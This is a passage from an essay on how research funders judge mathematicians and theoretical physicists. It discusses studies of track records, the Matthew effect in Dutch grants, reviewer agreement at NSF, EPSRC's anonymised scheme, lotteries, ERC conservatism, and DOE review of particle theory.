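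Some of the detours were very valuable. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal partly for a result in topology, then took up oscillators, such as pendulums and springs. This stunned a young physicist who heard about it, because physics students learn about oscillators early in their training. Smale then built the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. A funder who had paid him to do more topology would have had to count that work as a failure.

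The comparison has some weaknesses. A few of the contenders qualified by winning the Abel or Wolf Prize, which usually come late in a career, so the economists had partly chosen them for continuing to do well. But the results were similar without those contenders. The "after" period also starts soon after a triumph for medallists but at an age set by the rules for contenders, so some of the difference may be an ordinary lull after great work. And the number of papers is a poor measure of a mathematician, since Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would count as only one or two.

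The larger problem for a funder is that everyone in the study had a superb record. The medallists still averaged 3.1 papers a year over their careers, far more than most mathematicians. The study therefore can't show how well a record distinguishes between ordinary good applicants, which is what an NSF panel mostly has to do. It does suggest that even a superb record predicts whether a mathematician will do good work better than it predicts which subject she will work on next. That favours awards like the Simons Foundation's, which let her change subject.

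### Applicants on either side of a Dutch funding line

A CV also lists grants and prizes, which are less trustworthy than theorems. Early recognition tends to bring more recognition than merit alone would explain, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. The effect is hard to measure because a scientist who keeps winning may simply be better than her rivals.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, avoided this problem by studying early-career grants in the Netherlands. The national research council awards Veni grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate. It ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so which of them get the money is close to chance. If their careers then diverge, the grant is probably the reason.

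Their careers did diverge. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received more than twice as much as the narrow losers from the Dutch council's larger grants and the ERC's Starting and Consolidator Grants, a difference of about €180,000. These figures exclude the Veni grant.

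Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant. But among applicants, about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant, well short of the winners' 26%.

Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding line in publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two), so by these measures the winners had not earned their advantage with better work. Later reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covers all subjects together, and in mathematics a grant could easily help somebody prove a better theorem without increasing their number of papers.

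Applicants whom the reviewers ranked higher had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, so the ranking correlated with later output, at least on these measures. The study therefore does not show that track records are worthless, but it does give panels reason to be careful about earlier grants. A panel that counts an earlier grant in an applicant's favour may be rewarding her for the luck of having landed just above the funding line.

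Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should stop showing reviewers an applicant's earlier awards. A mathematics panel would lose little information, since it could still judge the applicant's theorems. The researchers also suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good researchers don't give up. Williams kept applying after six refusals, but 60% of the Dutch applicants who narrowly missed a Veni grant never applied for the mid-career grant.

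### What a study of NSF found in the 1970s

Critics in the 1970s argued, roughly, that NSF reviewers mainly rewarded reputation, so that well-known scientists at famous universities would win funding for whatever they proposed. The National Academy of Sciences had the charge examined. *Peer review in the National Science Foundation* (Cole, Rubin and Cole, 1978) compared reviewers' ratings and NSF's decisions on applications to several programs, including algebra, with the applicants' ages, publications, citations and universities.

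Garfield's *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* reports that researchers concluded grant peer review worked fairly. Proposals with high ratings usually won grants, and an applicant's age and track record had little effect on the outcome. Reviewers from prestigious universities did not favor proposals from other prestigious universities. The same researchers had already reported no evidence for the critics' charges in a 1977 Scientific American article, *Peer Review and the Support of Science*.

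Cole and his co-authors found that applicants with many papers and citations, earlier NSF grants or posts in prestigious departments won more often than others. But the ratings predicted NSF's decisions much better than any of these measures of standing did.

This is reassuring about how NSF turned ratings into awards, but less so about the ratings themselves, because the reviewers knew whose proposals they were reading. Suppose a reviewer would rate a stranger's plan Good, but rates the same plan Excellent because a famous algebraist wrote it. Her fame would then seem to add little in the statistics, because the rating already includes its effect. The reviewer may also be right to rate her plan higher, if famous algebraists more often make vague plans work. To find out how much the name matters, NSF would have had to show the same proposal to some reviewers with the name and to others without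 it.

The weak influence of track record is still evidence against the simplest complaint, that eminent scientists win regardless of what they write. But the average over several sciences may not apply to algebra, where reviewers can check less of the plan and have more reason to rely on the record. The visitors who read NSF's mathematics files in 2020 thought panels had favoured a few famous applicants in this way.

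Mitroff and Chubin critiqued the study at about the same time in *Peer Review at the NSF*, but they had seen only a preliminary version. The evidence is also nearly 50 years old, and NSF has since changed its criteria and procedures.

### Yitang Zhang and the gaps between primes

All these studies compare people who were already competing for grants or prizes. Yitang Zhang had little that would have got him into that competition. He finished his doctorate at Purdue University in 1991, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Yitang Zhang* (2014) lists jobs as an accountant and a delivery worker before he became a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in 1999. He was still a lecturer in 2013, teaching calculus to undergraduates and number theory to graduate students.

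In April 2013 Yitang Zhang sent a paper on the twin primes conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals in the subject. The conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. Within months other mathematicians had used his work to bring the number below 5,000.

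When Yitang Zhang submitted his paper, the journal's editors had never heard of him. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*, the number theorist Peter Sarnak recalls that Zhang was "not a fellow who had done much before". Editors of such journals often get grand claims from obscure authors, and most of these are presumably wrong. According to Klarreich's *Prime Gap*, the editors took Zhang's paper seriously because he wrote very clearly and had complete command of recent work on the problem. They sent it to referees who happened to be visiting the Institute. The journal accepted the paper three weeks later, which is extremely fast for mathematics, and one referee called its main results "of the first rank".

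The journal could do this because it had the whole proof, which a referee who doubted the author could check line by line. If Zhang had applied for funding in 2010, he could have offered only an approach to a famous problem and a thin record since his doctorate. A funder who chose by record would have turned him down. That decision would not have been careless, because nothing in his record distinguished him from other lecturers with the same ambition.

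A careful reader of his plan might have done a little better. The *Annals* editors noticed his command of the subject before anyone had checked the proof, and some of that might have been visible in a proposal. It would have shown that he was a serious number theorist, but not that he would succeed where more famous ones had failed.

Zhang's case alone can't show that funders should pay less attention to records, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Wiles's case likewise can't show how often seven years of silence end in a proof. At the $70,000 a year that Williams received, supporting 1,000 lecturers with records like Zhang's would cost $70 million a year, about a third of what NSF offers under its current call for mathematics. This would be a bargain if ten of them produced work like Zhang's and probably a poor use of the money if none did, but nobody knows which outcome is closer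 to the truth.

Zhang gained recognition quickly once the theorem was public. By December 2013 he had won two prizes, including the American Mathematical Society's Cole Prize in number theory, although the University of New Hampshire's *UNH Mathematician Zhang Receives Cole, Ostrowski Prizes* (2013) still described him as a lecturer. The university had made him a professor by September 2014, when he won a MacArthur Fellowship. From then on, funders who selected by track record would have strongly favored him.

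### EPSRC hides the names

A funder can try to help people like Zhang by hiding applicants' track records from reviewers. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which awards most of Britain's public research grants in mathematics, did this in 2020 with a pilot scheme called New Horizons, which offered up to £200,000 for up to two years of speculative research in the mathematical and physical sciences.

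In its call, EPSRC (2020) asked for a four-page case with no names, no track record, no detailed work plan and no references that might identify the author. It reserved the right to reject any proposal that let a reader infer who wrote it. Reviewers judged only how exciting, high quality and potentially transformative the research was. Applicants also wrote two pages on their ability to do the work, but the reviewers never saw those pages. EPSRC suspended its policy on repeatedly unsuccessful applicants, so people it had often refused could compete on the same terms as everyone else.

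A panel ranked the proposals while they were still anonymous. Only then did it learn who the applicants were and consider whether they could do what they proposed. UKRI (2025), EPSRC's umbrella body, reports that this last step did not change the ranking.

This is limited evidence. The panel had just spent its meeting agreeing on a ranking, and the call told it only to confirm that applicants were able to deliver, so it had little reason to start again. Members might have produced a different list if they had seen the names first. Still, they could have demoted applicants with weak records but did not. At a minimum, they found nobody near the top whom they thought incapable of the work.

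UKRI counts 1,203 applications and 133 awards in this first round, a success rate of 11%. EPSRC had planned to spend £10 million. According to UKRI's *New horizons for research through adventurous projects*, it gave almost £25.5 million to 126 projects. There are probably more awards than projects because some joint projects received a separate grant for each university.

EPSRC's (2021) list of mathematics awards includes one such pair. Professors Loeffler at Warwick and Zerbes at University College London won linked grants for work on the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous unproved statement about the rational solutions of elliptic curves and related equations. Other winning mathematics projects ranged from statistical shape analysis to models of how the Amazon rainforest might collapse. Among famous universities, Imperial College London won 13 of the 126 projects, according to Dunning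 and Brogan's *13 New Horizons grants awarded to Imperial academics for adventurous research*. Without knowing how many people applied from Imperial, we can't say whether it would have won more or fewer with its name on the proposals.

In EPSRC's survey, reported in Cambridge Network's *Speculative research ideas sought through New Horizons opportunity*, 93% of applicants found applying to the scheme easier than usual. Among reviewers, 74% thought anonymity had removed bias and 66% said it helped them focus on the science. But reviewers may not notice their own biases. EPSRC received so many applications that it gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback.

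### What the 2025 evaluation measured

EPSRC (2025) later compared the first round with its ordinary grants in the same subjects, checking whether success rates differed by sex, ethnicity, disability or age. For each comparison, its analysts shuffled the labels among applicants 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

In the ordinary grants, white applicants did better than others by more than chance could easily explain. Their advantage was smaller in New Horizons, and the drop was also larger than chance would normally produce. The differences by sex and disability shrank slightly or hardly at all, and EPSRC found no clear trend with age.

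This is fairly weak evidence that anonymity helped. EPSRC made six such comparisons between schemes, over two rounds, and only this one was statistically significant. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will be significant by luck. New Horizons also differed from the ordinary grants in other ways, including shorter proposals, smaller awards and a single criterion. UKRI warns against attributing the result to any one of these changes.

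The evaluation also leaves out the evidence that matters most for choosing theorists. EPSRC didn't compare the winners with ordinary grant holders on publication record or on how famous their universities were, so we don't know whether anonymity let in anyone whom a normal panel would have rejected for a thin record. It also didn't look at what the winners went on to prove, although enough time had passed for the two-year projects to finish.

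In the second round, in 2021, EPSRC moved to engineering and computing and reduced anonymity. Applicants first sent an anonymous one-page outline. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and the panel knew who they were during the final ranking. EPSRC received 770 applications and made 77 awards.

### Why a mathematician is hard to hide

Anonymity works best when many people could have written the same proposal. In a small branch of mathematics, perhaps a dozen people use a particular method, and a reviewer who knows the branch well enough to judge a proposal will probably know all of them. Specialists may well have guessed who was proposing to extend work on the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. EPSRC has not published figures on how often reviewers recognised an author.

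Williams's proposal on braid varieties shows why the rule would be awkward for theorists, whose partial results both show that a plan is feasible and help identify the applicant. His best evidence was the theorem in his preprint with three colleagues. If he cited it and said he planned to build on it, a reviewer could narrow the author down to four people, and EPSRC could have rejected the proposal. If he left it out, the reviewer would lose the strongest reason to think his method worked. The same applies to the software he had written and to the six talks at a selective conference.

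The rule therefore disadvantages applicants with a distinctive line of work the most. Applicants who are unknown or starting on a new subject have little to remove from their proposals. Voevodsky could have described his plan for new foundations without mentioning his theorems in geometry, but by 2010 enough people had heard him talk about it that they would have recognised it anyway. Zhang could have submitted the same four pages he would have written under his own name.

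## Whether reviewers agree, and whether they avoid risk

Hiding an applicant's name removes one reason for reviewers to favour her, but they can still disagree about her idea. If reviewers often disagree, her chances depend partly on who reads her proposal. And if divided reviewers tend to settle on the safer choice, funders will reject some of the bold research they say they want.

### The same proposals, reviewed twice

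The best-known test of agreement used proposals that NSF had already decided on. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon took 150 of them from solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics. In each subject, NSF had funded 25 and declined 25. The National Academy of Sciences recruited new reviewers, nearly four per proposal on average, to rate the proposals by NSF's criteria.

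The researchers then ranked the 50 proposals in each subject twice, once by the average rating from NSF's reviewers and once by the average from the new reviewers. Harnad (1985) explains in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* that they counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About a quarter of the proposals were reversed. Chance alone would have reversed half, so the result was midway between pure luck and perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that a proposal's success depended about half on its merits and the applicant's, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

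The researchers also checked for bias, since NSF's program officers could have chosen reviewers who would favour certain applicants. If so, the new reviewers should have preferred different kinds of proposals from the old ones. The new reviewers were about 7% harsher on average, but the researchers found no sign of a systematic difference in preferences. The reversals seem to have come from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

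In solid-state physics, a single rating depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. The researchers converted NSF's grades into numbers from 10 (Poor) to 50 (Excellent), with 10 points between grades. Ratings of the same proposal had a variance of about 49, so a reviewer was typically about 7 points away from the proposal's average. The proposals themselves differed less, with a variance of about 24, or typically 5 points.

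Averaging ratings reduces the effect of disagreement, because harsh and generous reviewers partly cancel out. With four reviewers, the variance due to disagreement falls from 49 to about 12, and differences between proposals account for about two-thirds of the variation in the averages. This fits the correlation of 0.62 that the researchers found between the two groups' average ratings.

A funder can use these numbers to estimate how much adding reviewers would help. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 implies that about 29% of proposals will rank in the top half with one group of reviewers and the bottom half with the other, close to the quarter that actually did. Doubling the number of reviewers to eight in each group would lower the figure to about 22%, which still leaves a lot to luck. With two, the minimum that NSF adopted in December 2025, it would rise to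 about 35%.

### Whether disagreement is the same as luck

Stevan Harnad, who edited a journal that published scientists' comments on each other's work, thought "reversal" was too strong. The experiment repeated the ratings but not the decisions. NSF's program officers also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they had advice from a panel, which the experiment left out. A physics proposal that moved from 24th place to 27th counted as a reversal, though an officer would probably have seen little difference between the two.

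Harnad also objected to treating reviewers' disagreement as chance. One physicist may notice a weakness in the method while another sees why the result would matter, and both can be right. An officer learns more from their comments than from those of two reviewers who agree. NSF's officers seem to have used disagreement this way, since they tended to ask for more reviews when the first four differed too much.

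This is a fair criticism of the researchers' language, but it doesn't help the applicant much. The experiment separated differences between proposals from differences between reviewers, but couldn't distinguish careless reviewers from thoughtful ones who valued different things. In either case, an applicant whose proposal goes to the wrong physicist may lose the grant, unless the officer reads the comments carefully enough to correct for it.

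Later figures from Australia show less agreement. Carole Lee compares studies by how far a single reviewer's rating reflects the proposal, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Solid-state physics at NSF scored 0.32. A 2003 study of the Australian Research Council by Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond found 0.19 in the physical sciences and 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities. By the same estimate as before, two groups of four Australian reviewers would put about a third of physical science proposals in different halves of their rankings.

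Stephen Cole argues in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that reviewers in physics agree no more than those in economics or history, because no science has much consensus at its frontier, where researchers are still working out what is true. He thinks funders will inevitably reject many worthwhile proposals and support some of little value.

None of the three subjects in the 1981 experiment was mathematics. The researchers' earlier study of NSF had included algebra, but nobody reviewed the algebra proposals again for the experiment. NSF also doesn't seem to have run the two-panel test that its visitors suggested in 2020. The nearest figures for NSF's mathematics panels are those from solid-state physics.

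Mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct, so they might also agree about proposals more often than physicists do. But a proposal doesn't contain the proof, and judging whether an approach looks promising depends more on taste. Grades in mathematics also bunch near the top, so even small disagreements can change how proposals rank.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

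If a second set of reviewers would have chosen differently, a funder can admit that luck is involved and use a partial lottery. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder chooses among those at random. Some funders award grants to the best proposals outright and draw lots only among those near the cut-off.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Reviewers check whether a proposal is viable and could transform its field, but they don't rank the proposals that pass. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants about this in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported one for other grants.

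These replies show that many applicants will put up with a lottery, at least for speculative research. But fewer than half of the people contacted answered, and a survey can't measure whether the draw picked better projects than a panel would have.

When reviewers can't reliably tell the remaining proposals apart, choosing among them by lottery should sacrifice little quality. It could also reduce the Matthew effect, since later panels would have less reason to be impressed by a grant won in a draw. The funder could also measure the effect of its grants more reliably than by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, because only chance would determine which of the remaining proposals were funded.

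If Harnad is right and reviewers disagree for good reasons, an officer who reads their comments might choose better than a lottery, which ignores the comments. How much this matters depends on how many proposals enter the draw. The Dutch reviewers in Bol's study gave higher scores to applicants who went on to publish more, so a draw among all reasonable proposals would probably ignore some good judgement. A draw among only the five or six on either side of the cut-off would ignore much less.

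The ERC could try a draw among its top-rated proposals, since it can't afford to fund them all.

### What ERC panels make of "groundbreaking"

Cautious and daring proposals have the same chance once they are in a lottery. But reviewers may already have rejected some daring proposals before the draw, so a funder also needs to know whether reviewers avoid risk.

In *Conservatism and risk-taking in peer review*, Luukkonen (2012) interviewed members and chairs of the first ERC panels to study how the panels worked in practice. The ERC had told them to look for groundbreaking research. She argued that controversy and uncertainty are central to proposals for such research, because reviewers can judge the proposals only by what is already known. She concluded that peer review "in some ways constrains" truly innovative research, despite the ERC's aims.

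*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) quotes an interview in which a chemistry panel member advised applicants not to be "fooled by the ERC adage" of high risk and high gain, and to remember feasibility. Maria Leptin quotes the view of some other panel members that, with grants so large, "we cannot afford that this would fail".

A funder with hundreds of grants can accept most of them missing their main aim if a few succeed spectacularly. A panel that judges each grant separately, and imagines having to defend it if it fails, will understandably be more cautious than the funder should want.

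Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2018) also found signs of conservatism in the reports that panels write. In *Linguistic analysis reveals the hidden details of research grant proposal peer review*, they counted positive and negative words in these reports and compared them with the applicants' scores. They thought that high-risk, high-gain proposals were unlikely to succeed.

### Applicants with unusual papers

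Interviews and reports can show how reviewers think, but not how much reviewers' caution lowers an applicant's chance of funding. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan tried to measure this with ERC data on 10,036 applications made between 2007 and 2013. They couldn't see the proposals or the reviewers' marks, so they looked at what each applicant had published in the previous five years.

The economists measured novelty by the journals that a paper cites. A paper makes a new combination if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scores higher when the journals come from more distant subjects. The economists called an applicant novel if at least one of her papers scored in the top 1% of its field, and about 14% of applicants met this standard. Earlier research had found that such papers are more likely than others to become highly cited and also more likely to be hardly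 cited at all, as one would expect of risky work.

The economists found a penalty for novelty when they compared applicants who were similar in other ways, such as field, country, number of papers and whether they had a highly cited paper. The raw success rates showed no strong overall penalty. The economists estimated that novelty would have lowered an otherwise typical applicant's chance of success from 10% to about 7%, while a paper among the 1% most cited in its field would have raised it to about 20%.

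The penalty applied even to applicants with a highly cited paper. On the same scale, an applicant with both a highly cited paper and a novel one had about a 15% chance, compared with 20% for an applicant whose record was highly cited but not novel.

The economists found a larger penalty for novelty among early-career researchers than among senior ones, but the evidence for the difference is weak. Starting from the same 10%, novelty left early-career applicants with about 6.8% and senior ones with 7.3%. The gap was wider among applicants who had no highly cited paper, at roughly 6% and 8%, but even this could easily be chance. A difference would make sense, because novel papers take longer to gain recognition and a young researcher may have to apply before anyone has noticed hers. Reviewers may also tolerate strange ideas more readily from somebody famous.

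The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was stronger for people outside the top host institutions. An unusual record might therefore do the most harm to an unknown mathematician at a minor university.

The grants may have changed what people worked on. Early-career winners became more likely to publish novel papers than applicants who reached the second step and lost, partly because the losers cut back on novel work after the rejection. The economists cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty isn't rewarded, which would mean that a cautious panel also affects research it doesn't fund.

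Leptin replied in Science|Business that the study measures only one kind of novelty. She said that someone who cites unusual combinations of journals is probably working between two subjects, and that the ERC already knew such proposals did slightly worse because they needed experts from more than one panel. She added that many novel applicants won grants, and that the ERC has since stopped assessing feasibility in the first step of evaluation. She also said that senior applicants faced no penalty for novelty, but the 2022 version of the study found one that was less certain and only slightly smaller than the penalty for early-career applicants.

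Her point about the measure matters most for mathematicians. Somebody could prove a famous conjecture with a completely new argument but cite only journals that number theorists always cite together. The economists would not have counted that paper as novel. They could more easily have detected Voevodsky's move towards computer-checked proofs, because it combined mathematics and computer science. Their main results also pool all subjects, so the penalty for mathematicians could be larger, smaller or absent.

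The better evidence about proposals themselves comes from medicine. Veugelers and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave lower marks to research proposals that combined keywords in ways no published paper had. The most novel proposals accounted for the result. The researchers thought experts misjudge ideas when they have to reason beyond what they know, and there is no obvious reason why mathematicians should be immune.

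### How the ERC graded its own projects

The European Research Council (ERC) has more favorable evidence. Between 2015 and 2022, it had experts grade a random sample of about 40% of the projects from its first seven years of calls, two years after each project finished. In *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), it reports that the experts judged 20% of the projects to be scientific breakthroughs, 58% major advances and 20% incremental, and found no appreciable contribution in 2%.

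The ERC's governing council chose three or four experts for each grading panel, and outside specialists helped when needed. At least one member of each panel had never served on an ERC panel or held an ERC grant, but according to European Research Council (2018), the other two or three were former ERC panel members. No member could grade a project they had helped select. Members read the original plan, the grant holder's final report and a citation analysis, and the ERC urged them to rely mainly on the content of the publications.

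This is a more serious effort than most funders make, but it favours the ERC in several ways. Most of the graders had served on panels that chose projects by the same method, so they had some reason to think the method worked. They started from the grant holder's own report of her success, and they knew that every project had won a highly competitive grant.

The grades seem generous, too. The ERC defined a breakthrough as revolutionary work that had created a new paradigm, quickly and profoundly changed an accepted one, or produced findings or tools that swept through a field. If the sample was representative, the roughly 4,400 grants it made in those years led to nearly 900 breakthroughs. This is possible if the definition includes revolutions in very small fields, but a breakthrough would then be a smaller achievement than the definition suggests.

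The largest gap is that nobody graded the projects the ERC turned down. Good researchers often find a way to continue without a particular grant. If 18% of the rejected applicants had made breakthroughs anyway, the ERC's 20% would look much less impressive. A funder could learn more by also grading the later work of people who narrowly missed a grant, without telling the graders who had been funded.

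The ERC also infers that it could spend more without lowering its standards, because the share of breakthroughs held steady while the number of grants rose from nearly 300 a year to 900. This is good evidence only if the graders applied a fixed standard. If they tended to give the top grade to the best fifth of whatever they read, the share would have held steady even if quality had fallen.

The graders described about 65% of the projects as high-risk and high-gain, but they already knew the results. Work that transformed a field will seem to have had a lot to gain, which may help to explain why 83% of the breakthroughs got this label. The low number of complete failures doesn't prove that the ERC was too cautious, since a project can miss its main aim and still produce a major advance.

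The projects the ERC celebrates include András Stipsicz's work on low-dimensional topology in Budapest, which solved long-standing conjectures and trained a group of younger mathematicians. Stipsicz said that without the grant he could not have given all his time to the work or built up the group. His account is plausible, but the grades alone don't show how much the money contributed.

The graders' advice could make future panels more cautious. When a project did poorly, the specific fault they named most often was overambition. They recommended that applicants test their main hypothesis early, where possible, and include a backup plan. If panels insist on early tests, they will favour problems that are already partly solved.

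### How averages remove divisive proposals

Panels can reject risky proposals even when no individual reviewer is especially cautious. Veugelers and her colleagues argue that such proposals tend to divide reviewers, because they may turn out either very well or very badly. Averaging the reviewers' scores then puts these proposals at a disadvantage.

Suppose three reviewers mark proposals from 1 to 5, and the funder supports those with an average of at least 4. A proposal with marks of 4, 4 and 4 wins a grant, although nobody thought it outstanding. Another with marks of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.67 and is rejected, even though two reviewers gave it the top mark.

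The two enthusiasts can't make up for the critic, because the scale stops at 5. If one reviewer gives a 5 and the others give 3, the average is again 3.67, so a single enthusiast can't rescue a proposal. As money becomes scarcer, the cut-off rises. At 4.5, two 5s and a 3 are no longer enough, so one reviewer who finds the idea merely good can prevent it from being funded. At the success rates ERC applicants now face, one doubtful reader may often decide the outcome.

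Discussion can correct some of this, and the ERC now requires it for any proposal that gets a high enough mark from even one reader. But ERC panels usually try to reach a consensus, and they may agree most easily on proposals that nobody dislikes.

Disagreement among reviewers is not in itself a reason to prefer a proposal. A reviewer who objects may be the only one who knows that a similar approach failed ten years ago, or that the conjecture is false. An average score doesn't include such reasons.

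Some funders give reviewers a wild card, which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has done this in Villum Experiment, a programme for unusual ideas. Reviewers in the programme don't know who the applicants are, which makes it harder to use a wild card to fund a friend, though in a small field a reviewer may guess who wrote a proposal.

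A funder would have to limit the number of cards. ERC panels have had 13 to 17 members, including the chair, and the mathematics panel for the 2025 Advanced Grants had nine winners. If every member had played a card on a different proposal, the cards would have outnumbered the grants, leaving none for the panel to award jointly. One or two cards per panel would leave most of the money for proposals with broad support.

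Reviewers may also hesitate to use these cards. NSF once had a scheme for small exploratory grants that let a program officer fund risky research without outside review. Wagner and Alexander evaluated it in 2013 and found that officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though a number of the projects had produced transformative results. Veugelers and her colleagues took this as a sign that the officers were averse to risk. An officer who decides alone also has nobody to share the blame with if the project fails. A funder could reduce this hesitation by requiring each panel to use its card, so that a reviewer would have to choose the most promising rejected proposal instead of deciding whether to take a risk.

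## How theoretical physics is judged when neither proof nor experiment can decide

A theoretical physics panel may support a theory for forty years without learning whether it describes the world, whereas a mathematics panel that backs a risky proposal can later find out whether the proof is right.

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published a theory that combined three of the four known forces into one. It explained why the charges of the electron and the proton cancel exactly, which physicists previously had to assume. It also implied that protons occasionally decay. Experimenters watched thousands of tons of water underground, saw no decays, and by the mid-1980s had ruled out the simplest version of the theory. Nobody had found a mistake in its mathematics, but a correct calculation only shows what would happen if the theory were true.

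The fourth force, gravity, is much harder to test at the Planck length, 10⁻³³ centimetres, where it should combine with quantum mechanics. Polchinski points out in *All Strung Out?* that you would have to magnify an atom a billion times to reach the size of a coffee cup, and the Planck length a trillion trillion times to reach the size of an atom. No planned experiment comes close to probing this length, so physicists have to look for indirect evidence.

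Theoretical physicists don't usually wait for proofs. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, wrote that "physics is not mathematics" and that physicists rely more on calculation, modelling and cross-checking. In a later exchange he said a good physical argument is like a web, which can survive a broken strand, whereas a rigorous proof is like a chain and fails if any link breaks. Reviewers can check some of the lines of support for a physical argument, but they may disagree about how many hold up.

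### How the Department of Energy reviews particle theory

The US Department of Energy (DOE) provides about 85% of US particle physics funding, according to *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* by Rameika (2026), who heads the field at DOE. NSF, the other main public funder, judges physics proposals by the same two criteria as mathematics proposals, though in fiscal 2024 it funded a larger share of those in physics, which include experiments, than of those in mathematics.

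The Department of Energy (DOE) gives applicants nine pages for each senior researcher and doesn't allow letters of recommendation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) to the DOE Comparative Review in HEP* (2025). At least three experts review each proposal. A panel then compares the proposals, and each member ranks them individually. DOE's program managers, who do much the same job as NSF's program officers, use the reviews and rankings to decide whom to recommend for funding and how much to recommend.

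In 2016 DOE listed its criteria in order of importance: scientific merit, method, the team and its resources, the budget, and relevance to DOE's mission. Reviewers had to consider how likely the work was to achieve valuable results and whether the methods were likely to lead to valid conclusions. The listed questions did not cover how likely the theory was to be true, so two theorists with incompatible accounts of gravity could both get top marks.

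DOE also asks theorists for more planning than they can honestly offer. In *DOE High Energy Physics Theoretical Research Program*, Kilgore (2024) tells applicants to include a timeline for their main activities. Applicants for DOE's early-career awards should outline a five-year timeline "with key deliverables and personnel". These awards pay a university researcher at least $875,000 over five years, and about 12% of applicants in particle physics succeed.

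Program managers also consider whether a proposal fits the strategic plan that a panel of particle physicists wrote in 2023. Most of the plan's main recommendations concern experiments. Kilgore says theorists may work on topics outside DOE's experimental programme, but that proposals close to the department's mission and the plan do best in review.

The competition covers only a small part of the theory budget. In 2024 about half of the budget went to national laboratories and a third to university grants that DOE had already promised, leaving about 17% for new grants, renewals, conferences and summer schools.

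New groups rarely got any of it in the two years for which the Department of Energy (2015) and Patwa (2016), in *FY2016 HEP University Comparative Review Statistics and Lessons Learned*, give figures for theory:

| Fiscal year | Groups DOE already funded | Groups it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24 of 26 won grants | 3 of 17 |
| 2016 | 21 of 23 | 2 of 14 |

Outside experts who examined the programme in 2010 warned that DOE seemed to judge grants by the "historical strength of the group" instead of its current work. They doubted that new investigators and risky projects could compete. Partly in response, DOE began regular comparative panels in 2012, so the figures in the table come from the reformed system.

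They don't prove favouritism, because DOE had chosen the established groups in earlier competitions and those groups may well have been better. The system was also more open to new individuals than to new groups. In 2016, six of the nine junior theory professors without previous DOE funding won support. Only two new groups won grants that year, so most of the six had probably joined groups that DOE already funded. A young theorist's best route to DOE funding may therefore be to get hired by a department that has a grant, and the department decides what kind of theorist it wants.

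*HEP to DPF* (Rameika, 2026) shows that the Department of Energy's spending on particle physics research, excluding projects and operations, fell by 8% between fiscal 2025 and 2026. University grants for theory and experiment together fell from $144.8 million to $137.4 million. The department has also told senior appointees to use independent judgement instead of automatically accepting reviewers' recommendations, and to make sure that grants have "clear benchmarks for success" (Department of Energy, 2026). Such benchmarks will be hard to set for work on quantum gravity.

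### Smolin's charge and Polchinski's reply

String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations behaves like the particle that would carry gravity. Few physicists took it seriously until 1984, when string theorists solved some problems that had blocked other attempts to unify the forces. Lindley recalls in *Strung Out* that early string theorists struggled to find jobs. By 2006, however, it was hard to get a job in a leading theory department without working on strings.

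Lee Smolin, a physicist who had worked on string theory and on a rival called loop quantum gravity, argued in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics* that the influence of leading string theorists over appointments had damaged the subject. String theory had made no testable prediction, yet its leaders wrote the references and sat on the committees that chose the next generation of physicists. He reported that in fifteen years American research universities had appointed only three assistant professors who worked on other approaches to quantum gravity, all in one research group.

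Smolin wanted departments to hire people for their independence and ability, whichever approach they followed, and to stop any approach from dominating before experiments supported it. He thought the system rewarded skilled craftspeople over "seers", who question the foundations. Peter Woit, another critic, had similarly proposed in *String Theory* that theory groups find young people with original ideas and employ them for long enough to make progress.

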